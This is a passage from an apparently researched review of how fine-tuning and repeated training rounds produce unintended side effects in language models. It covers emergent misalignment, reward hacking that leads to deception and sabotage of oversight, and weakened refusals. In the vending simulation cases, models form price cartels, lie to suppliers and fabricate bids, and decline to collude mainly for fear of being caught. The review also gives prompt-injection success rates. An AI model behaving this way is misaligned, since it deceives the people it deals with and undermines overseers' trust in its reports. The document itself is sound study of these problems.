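Training on insecure code produced an average shift in discrimination of about 0.18. The shift is the increase in the rate of bad answers divided by the largest increase possible, so a model that discriminated in 10% of its answers before training and 26% afterwards would have a shift of about this size (0.16/0.90). The models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions that most researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Models trained on wrong mathematics answers also scored 0.00 on those questions, but their shift in deception was 0.31. Before training, they were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of their answers on the deception test, so this shift means a rise of roughly 9 to 17 percentage points.

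The eight questions tracked the overall amount of change reasonably well (a rank correlation of 0.84 across 104 fine-tuned models). They were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who added these questions to an evaluation suite would probably notice a severe case, but could miss a model that had only become more deceptive.

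### Old bird names and warmer answers

Narrow data can also change a model in ways that are odd rather than malicious. In later work, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count six datasets in that work, with side effects ranging from personas of past eras to a pro-Israel slant. They have since generated 6,575 datasets with unexpected effects, which they describe in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*.

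Training on the bird names may have this effect because they occur mostly in old books. A model that associates the names with the 19th century can fit the new examples by making everything from that period more probable, and nothing in the training data discourages this.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such associations on purpose. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They mixed these documents with ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the mixture, as in pretraining. Then they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. After this fine-tuning, the model began to urge users to let their friendships drift away.

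They repeated this with two other characters, using two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. The trait they had not trained appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It did not appear after training on the documents alone or on the style alone. The result also depended on which trait they trained. One character was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. When they trained Qwen to be interested in chemistry instead, the wish for conquest appeared in only 10% of answers. They then added a second set of documents, about a different character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Qwen, trained only to sound like a rubber duck, now recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had mentioned the two traits together.

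The percentages are rough because each comes from only ten answers to each of ten questions, but the difference from the controls is large. Testing the model before the last step would not have revealed the unwanted trait, which was still at zero.

Hahm and colleagues cite a more practical example from Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to respond more warmly and found that the models also became more sycophantic. A learned association could explain this too, since warmth and agreement often go together in human conversation. A company that makes its assistant friendlier should therefore test whether it still corrects users' mistakes.

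### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data could make a model comply with more harmful requests. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found the same effect in newer models fine-tuned on mathematics and database queries. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues investigated whether the model is forgetting its safety training, as neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one.

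The researchers first taught a LLaMA2-7B base model to refuse harmful requests, using 5,000 such requests and 5,000 harmless ones that looked similar. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs on school mathematics, judging whether film reviews were positive, or Python code. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with three methods designed to prevent forgetting. The middle columns show the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

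| Method | After mathematics | After film reviews | After code | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Replaying safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Preserving internal activity | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Protecting important weights | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |

Replay mixes in safety examples equal to 5% of the new data and penalises the model for departing from its earlier output on them. Replay's success fits the forgetting explanation but doesn't prove it, since the model could instead be relearning refusal from the examples.

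Preserving internal activity is more informative because it uses no safety examples. It only keeps the activity in the model's last layer, on the new task's prompts, close to what it was before fine-tuning. During training on mathematics problems, this cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 2.7%. The harm must therefore come from how far the new task moves the model's internal activity, even on prompts that have nothing to do with safety. The method also made the model worse at mathematics, so the model may be safer partly because it learned less of the new task.

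Preventing one side effect can cause another. Alssum and colleagues replaced a tenth of the mathematics data with harmful examples. Replay still kept the attack success rate at 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have missed this increase.

### Learning to exploit graders

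Very few developers would knowingly train a model on insecure code or dangerous medical advice. But large developers do use reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where a model can sometimes earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader (reward hacking). The concern is that a model rewarded for cheating on code may become dishonest in other tasks.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning can lead to emergent misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues list such reward hacking among the known causes. Taylor and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning models on examples of reward hacking in otherwise harmless tasks, although *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

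Wang and colleagues also studied reward hacking on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The usual questions about ruling the world or making quick money would not have revealed this change. The two outcomes may also differ because the models learned different kinds of cheating, or learned them in different settings, so it is too early to conclude that exploiting graders generally makes a model malicious. An increase in deception alone would be a serious problem in a coding agent that reports on its own work.

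### Less variety and false confidence

Preference training can make a model's answers less varied and its probabilities less reliable, even if every answer is acceptable. A model is well calibrated if the answers it assigns a 60% probability are correct 60% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for choosing the best answer.

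Suppose a model can't tell which of three answers to a kind of question is right, and they turn out to be correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A well-calibrated model assigns those same probabilities. Now let a correct answer earn a reward of 1. The average rewards for the three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, Lambert's formula for the optimum gives the probabilities in the last column:

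| Answer | How often it is correct | Probability before | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.60 | 0.975 |
| Second | 30% | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Third | 10% | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The model now gives a probability of 97.5% to an answer that is wrong four times in ten. But its accuracy on randomly sampled answers has risen from 46% to 59%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a clear improvement. Accuracy under greedy decoding would not change, because the same answer was the most likely one before and after fine-tuning.

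The same arithmetic reduces variety when there is no single right answer. If two story openings start equally likely and the reward model scores them 0.7 and 0.4, the optimal model uses the first 95% of the time, so a slight preference among raters makes the output nearly uniform. Ren and Sutherland's runs with direct preference optimisation showed this kind of concentration in practice.

A real run may stop well short of the optimum, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how much diversity or calibration a particular model has lost. Measuring that requires sampling many answers to the same prompts before and after training, counting how many are substantially different, and comparing the model's probabilities with how often it is right.

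### Personas, forgetting or the reward

Three explanations have come up so far. Training on a narrow behaviour may strengthen a broader character or trait that the model already associates with it, the model may forget earlier training, or the reward may directly favour an unwanted trait. These explanations lead to different remedies, and the evidence suggests that none covers every case.

The best evidence for personas comes from a study of GPT-4o's internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked 1,000 of the 2.1 million features that had become more active after training on bad advice, then artificially strengthened or weakened them. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening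 it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which shows that the feature affects the behaviour.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when it was trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The training gave it only a score for each answer, with no malicious text to imitate. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona, which suggests that the training drew on a character learned in pretraining.

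Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer. They argue that a general evil persona would affect all prompts alike. To test this, they compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models instructed to act evil, using a broader set of 2,000 prompts.

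| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to act evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

The correlation was weak or reversed in three of the models given an evil instruction, as Li and colleagues predicted, but in Olmo it was as strong as after fine-tuning. The figures also look stronger than they would for single prompts, because they average scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and come from whichever layer gave the best result. Distance from the training data could also affect how strongly a prompt brings out a persona, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

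Their evidence against a single internal cause is harder to dismiss. Earlier work had found that different kinds of bad advice shift a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues found that in Olmo, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Removing the same known direction from every misaligned model could therefore make some of them worse. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every misaligned model they examined, but their sparse autoencoder work was on GPT-4o, so the results may differ because of the models.

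Forgetting explains weaker refusals well but emergent misalignment poorly. Wang and colleagues repeated their supervised training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it had no safety training to forget. The two effects also showed up on different tests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and found that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, but they saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a standard test of harmful requests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* provides some evidence that forgetting does contribute to misalignment, because models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). The researchers caution that this may instead reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

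The third explanation is that the reward favours the unintended trait directly, without any hidden association. If user ratings favour flattery, as they did for GPT-4o, reinforcement learning will produce more of it. This can't explain the insecure-code results, because supervised fine-tuning has no reward. When training does use a reward, developers can check this explanation beforehand by writing pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected trait and seeing which one scores higher.

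### Larger models and ordinary data

Much of this evidence comes from small open models, training data designed to be harmful, and questions chosen to bring out the effect. Betley and colleagues selected their eight main questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of these, but to only 6% of the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model would misbehave on questions of this kind. That rate would still be alarming in a product, although neither figure measures how often ordinary users would see such answers.

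Superficial features of the data also affect how much misalignment fine-tuning causes or removes. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to undo misalignment from insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw recovery within 40 examples, but their good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Anyone repairing a model with a small amount of good data should check that it has not just learned to write longer answers.

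Larger models do not seem to be safer. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67), and only open models with more than 200 billion parameters showed it consistently. For medical advice, the correlation was 0.90. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not have detected a threshold at 200 billion. Their least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any dataset. They suspect that their training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, affected too little of that model's unusual architecture. Their most affected model, Ministral 3 14B, also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to reduced capability.

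Ordinary data produce weaker and less predictable effects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written data and found broad misalignment only when fine-tuning had made the model slightly incoherent, or when the original model was already slightly misaligned. But harmless-looking data can also cause problems in large commercial models. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic traced an increase in dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to training data about business skills.

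Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight relatives of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruct model. That average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning because it includes the base model, which never had the instruct model's post-training. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points. One of the remaining seven models lost 14.2 points, and the other six lost an average of 1.3. Those six include one that improved by 6.2 points and one whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals.

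The derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B showed no loss of safety on average, but they became worse overall, mainly because they refused more harmless requests. A safety test with only harmful requests would have missed that change or even counted it as an improvement.

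## How do side effects pass from one round to the next?

A habit can survive from one version to the next even when a developer builds each version from a pretrained base model. This discards the previous version's weights, which should remove any habit stored in them, but developers reuse much more than weights. Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often over several releases. OpenAI has not said which of these releases shared a base model.

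### What a new round inherits

If a round continues from the last version's weights, the model keeps every habit that the new training doesn't counteract. A KL penalty against the last version makes these habits more likely to persist, because it penalizes any change from that version's behavior, including changes that would correct its faults.

Going back to the base model closes that route, but the training examples remain, and older models now write many of them. Suppose the old version uses a creature metaphor in 4% of its answers and human writers do so in 0.1%. If the old version wrote 40% of the examples for the next round, the share of examples with such a metaphor is

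0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 0.1% ≈ 1.7%

A new model that fits these invented examples well will use creature metaphors about 17 times as often as people do, even though it inherited no weights from the old version. It will use them less often than the old version did because the training data also includes human examples.

Reusing a reward model in the next round can undo the dilution because its errors carry over. By Lambert's formula for the optimum, a reward advantage of 0.1 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7. In the example, that would raise the share from 1.7% to 4.4%, slightly more than in the old version.

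A language model's own preferences also affect how it grades answers. Anthropic had Opus 4.7 score about 1,000 conversations for how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values the company wants its models to have. Anthropic warns that the scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases, although it doubts that this explains much of Opus 4.8's good result. These scores came from a test, but if a developer used the same kind of grader as a reward in training, its biases would directly shape the next model.

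Developers also reuse prompts, human-written examples and training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises a task. If this material caused a habit in an earlier model, a fresh model trained on it can learn the same habit.

Discarding older outputs is also risky, as Meta found in 2023 when it made several successive RLHF versions of its Llama 2 chat model. Part of the method was to fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers from best-of-n sampling. For the third version, Meta used only answers from the second. Meta's paper on Llama 2 reports that the third version struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poetry. In later rounds, Meta brought back the best answers from all earlier versions, which it reports fixed the problem. Staff had noticed the regression by reading outputs, and Meta published no figures, so its size is unknown. The second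 version's answers probably included too few good rhymes to maintain the skill. Old outputs are worth reusing because they help preserve skills, although they also preserve faults.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit across several model versions. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

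OpenAI took this first measurement because one person happened to ask for it. No evaluation had flagged the habit, and a single goblin in an answer looked harmless. Even the 175% figure did not seem especially alarming at the time. OpenAI has not published the absolute rate, so outsiders can't tell whether an ordinary user would have seen a goblin mentioned every week or once a year.

With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase, and a second investigation found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. The ratio between the two rates is

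(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

So the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as elsewhere. Training may not account for all of that difference, because the instructions asked for playful language and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games than other users do.

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

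OpenAI does not say how large the difference was. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case that playfulness accounted for part of the difference. Replacing only the goblin in an answer and scoring it again would show how much the goblin itself affected the score. Either way, the model would have learned to write about goblins, because an update makes everything in a high-scoring response more probable.

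### How the habit left its personality

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, which leaves the other third of the mentions unexplained. OpenAI therefore tracked how often goblins and gremlins appeared during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose together, by nearly the same proportion.

When the rate of a behavior rises by the same proportion on two prompts, its log-probability rises by the same amount on both. Ren and Sutherland's formula predicts this when the two prompts depend on the same weights in much the same way. For example, if the rate of goblin mentions tripled from 3% to 9% with the Nerdy instructions, and the rate elsewhere was 78 times lower, the lower rate would have tripled from about 0.04% to 0.12%, or one response in 870. A person reading a few hundred ordinary responses could easily have seen no goblins before or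 after the increase.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that spread the tic to later versions. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain the tic, so it becomes more common in the answers the model generates during training. When OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learns the tic as part of a good answer. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

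OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, he got something closer to a goblin. Staff testing the model in Codex noticed the goblin habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction there: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing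 the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the habit back.

The habit's rise in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that it no longer depended on the personality that had produced it. It is less clear how much the reused examples and the faulty reward each contributed. The examples were in GPT-5.5's data, but the reward may also have been active in its training, since OpenAI started that training before it knew about the problem. OpenAI has not published a comparison in which it removed only one of them, and it says the evidence suggests that the habit transferred from Nerdy training.

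Removing both the reward and the affected answers was sensible. In the invented example above, dropping the reward and keeping the old model's answers would leave creature metaphors in 1.7% of responses. Keeping the reward and filtering the old answers down to the human rate would leave them in about 0.3%, but the reward could then build the habit up again if the developer reused the resulting answers. A word filter also catches only the words someone has thought to include, so a filter for "goblin" alone would have missed the raccoons. It can't catch slight overconfidence, which can pass between rounds in the same way but isn't tied to particular words.

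Timing makes the problem worse because developers start training the next version while users are still finding faults in the current one, so corrections often arrive one version late.

### Removing a cause, and what it cost

Anthropic left some of Claude Opus 4.7's training out of the next version, Opus 4.8, because it had a more serious side effect. This training covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI agents that try to cheat or manipulate the model. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic reports that it "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

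Anthropic doesn't date this discovery or describe an experiment behind it, saying only that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment. The Opus 4.7 system card appeared on 16 April 2026, according to the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026), and outside test results for Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Anthropic may have made the discovery before releasing Opus 4.7, but if it did so afterwards, it had at most six weeks to act on it.

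The outside results came from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs had already reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than before, and showed none of the other behaviours.

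Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic reports these final balances for two settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
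|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the lower balances to the missing training, which left Opus 4.8 easier to scam and weaker at negotiating. That is plausible for the scams and prices, since the training covered those skills, but it doesn't explain why the gap grows from $2,184 at High to $7,945 at Max. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at Max as at High, so it filled its context (the text it can take into account at once) more often and had to replace its history with a summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost more information as a result. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run, which looks more like poor memory than excessive trust.

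The claim that the training caused dishonesty also relies on Anthropic's own account. The company may have compared models with and without this training, but it has published no such comparison. Opus 4.6 had already behaved deceptively in the same simulation, and Anthropic does not say whether that model had received similar training. Anthropic says only that the training "contributed to" the dishonesty, which could also have had other causes.

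Better behaviour in the simulation may also overstate how much the model changed. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually reasoned that it might get caught or break a rule, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation, and Andon Labs notes that it sometimes wondered what punishments the simulation might contain.

### Did the removal weaken resistance to prompt injection?

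Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack with hidden instructions than Opus 4.7 in most of Anthropic's tests, including computer use, where the regression was large. The table compares the two models in four settings, with reasoning on and Anthropic's extra safeguards off.

| Setting | What the figure measures | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | At least one success in 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
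| Coding | Success per attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| | At least one success in 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Computer use | Success per attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Browser use | Success per attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Anthropic removed training in which the model practised against manipulative agents, but it connects this removal only to the results in the vending simulation. It reports the injection tests separately and does not attribute their results to the removal. The removal could still have contributed, because such practice should make a model better at ignoring manipulative text.

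The pattern is also uneven. In coding, a single attack was three times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7, although attackers with 200 attempts did about equally well against both. In the browser, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better, but those attacks had been developed against Opus 4.7.

Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often. Perhaps the model became less suspicious in general, which would produce fewer false alarms and more successful attacks. Its refusal rate on harmful computer tasks fits this explanation. Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% of them and Opus 4.7 refused 89.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to Opus 4.8 starting tasks without examining their purpose. A general loss of suspicion could come from removing the training or from any other change between the two versions. The removal is a plausible cause of the weaker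 resistance, but the published evidence does not establish it.

Anthropic called honesty one of Opus 4.8's most prominent improvements and reported that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news report, goes further than Anthropic does and attributes the improvement at least partly to skipping the business training. That could be right, since dishonesty learned in business simulations might carry over to reports about code, but Anthropic has not published a test of that link either.

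### The behaviour comes back

Anthropic wrote in May that it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. Two weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, and some of the old behaviour returned. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate his prices. It also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from another distributor. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten with so few runs.

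Anthropic describes the same partial regression in Fable 5's system card but does not name a cause in training. Fable 5 may have had the new business training, or it may have picked up the behaviour from material it shared with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that behaved similarly. Fable 5 showed the dishonesty without matching Opus 4.7's success in business, as Andon Labs found that it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

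TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the next Opus model, Claude Opus 5, reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation and fabricated supplier bids along the way. For users, deception had returned within weeks of disappearing in Opus 4.8. Resistance to prompt injection also improved. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both traded successfully, deceived people in the simulation, and resisted injections better than Opus 4.8 in most settings. Training against adversaries might produce all of these traits together, but this is only a guess without knowing what Anthropic trained Opus 5 on.

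### Lost ability or changed behaviour?

Opus 4.8 performed better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from Max, so the model still had some of the skill it seemed to have lost. When comparing versions, people outside a company have often confused losing an ability with failing to show it at a particular setting.

The best-known case comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI's updates had made GPT-4 less capable.

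Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". On their reading, GPT-4 had changed its default guess and had never been good at the task.

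Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the test. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the March version had been doing more than guessing. They attributed part of the decline to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. This is again a change in behaviour, although it lowers accuracy as a lost ability would.

The study also found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly had dropped from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the test tried to run as part of the program. The code inside the marks could still be good, but a company's software that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have suddenly stopped working.

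If the model has lost the ability, the developer has to train it again, as Meta did for Llama 2 by bringing back old examples. If only the behaviour has changed, a different prompt or a line of code that strips the formatting may be enough. Chen and colleagues' first test could not distinguish these cases because it used one kind of question in one form, and the same answer was always correct.

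## Do side effects add up when training is repeated?

Side effects can add up over successive rounds of training, but they can also cancel, level off, reverse or stay hidden until a later round reveals them. Experiments that fine-tune small models several times in a row have produced nearly all of these patterns.

### Five patterns and their arithmetic

Suppose the first version of a model scores 90 on a test of some behaviour, then goes through ten more rounds of training. The table gives an invented example of each pattern.

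| Pattern | What happens in each round | Change in the tenth round | Change since the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss | The score falls by one point | −1 | −10 |
| Random change | The score rises or falls by one point, with equal chances | +1 or −1 | Typically 3.2 up or down |
| Levelling off | The score falls by a fifth of what is left | −2.4 | −80.3 |
| Reversal | The score falls by five points in odd rounds and regains them in even ones | +5 | 0 |
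| Hidden change | Nothing visible happens until the tenth round | −30 | −30 |

The figure of 3.2 comes from adding the variances of independent changes. Ten such changes, each with a standard deviation of one point, have a combined standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 points. This combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas a steady loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

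Random changes don't cancel for every behaviour, though. All ten changes to a behaviour will go in the same direction one time in 512. If a model has 1,000 separate behaviours that change in this way, about two of them will move by the full ten points, and the developer may not be testing either one.

A developer who compares each candidate only with the last version will miss a steady loss. Suppose the developer rejects any candidate that scores more than two points below its predecessor. A candidate that loses one point passes and becomes the new standard, so the next can lose another point and also pass, with no limit on the total loss.

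Noise makes the loss even harder to see. On a test with 500 questions, the difference between scores of 75% and 74% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a one-point loss could easily be chance. After ten such rounds, the gap between 75% and 65% is about 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the developer will see that gap only if they kept the first version's results on the same questions or test that version again.

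Comparing the model with its previous version is also misleading in other rows of the table. A drop of 2.4 points looks like an improvement on the first round's drop of 18, but it is smaller because the model has few points left to lose. In the reversal example, the last round looks like a gain of five points, but it only returns the model to its starting score.

### A small loss at every step

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 ordinary examples of each. They trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. After each subject, they computed a safety score by averaging the share of harmful requests the model refused, its truthfulness and its freedom from bias. The table gives averages over five runs.

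| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| With 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the losses grew over the first three subjects and then shrank to 11 and 8 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the refusal rate nearing its minimum. Training on each of the last two subjects still removed about a quarter of the remaining score, so the model had not become more resistant to damage.

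In the SafeAnchor row, the model lost points at a nearly steady rate, between 1.6 and 2.7 at each step and 9.8 in total. Scores varied by about one point between repeated runs, so a developer who had a single run and compared each model only with the previous one could easily have dismissed every loss as noise.

Guo and colleagues propose SafeAnchor to prevent this erosion. It uses 500 examples to estimate which directions in the adapter weights matter most for safe answers, and removes most of the movement in those directions from each update. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety prompts. The penalty measures change against the model from the previous step, so the reference point moves with the model.

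If a model's refusal rate falls more than 5% below the original model's, the method trains it for another 200 steps with safety examples mixed in. In five runs through the first three subjects, this happened after 3 of the 15 stages, and the extra training raised the refusal rate from 86.2% to 88.9% on average. If the method had compared each model with the one before it, a typical loss of two points would not have triggered the extra training.

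The absolute scores should be treated with some caution. Guo and colleagues use 91.4 as the starting value of both the refusal rate and the three-part average, which are different measures. Their starting score of 88.7 for Mistral-7B-Instruct is also surprisingly high. Even with perfect truthfulness and no bias, the model would have to refuse at least 66% of harmful requests to reach that score, whereas another team's Mistral model, tested with a different judge, complied with about half. The steady decline from step to step is easier to trust, because each method used the same test throughout.

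### The same data can do damage or undo it

If side effects added up, the order of training wouldn't matter. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of their first three subjects, and ordinary fine-tuning ended with scores between 40.5 and 44.9, a range about as wide as the variation they saw between repeated runs of one order.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found much larger differences. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on Python code, summaries of German news and science questions, again with adapters and 5,000 examples per task. After each task, they measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests. Llama's rate was 5.8% before fine-tuning, and the table shows how many percentage points each task added to it. Tasks trained second or third have two figures each because the other two tasks can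 come in either order.

| Task | Trained first | Trained second | Trained third |
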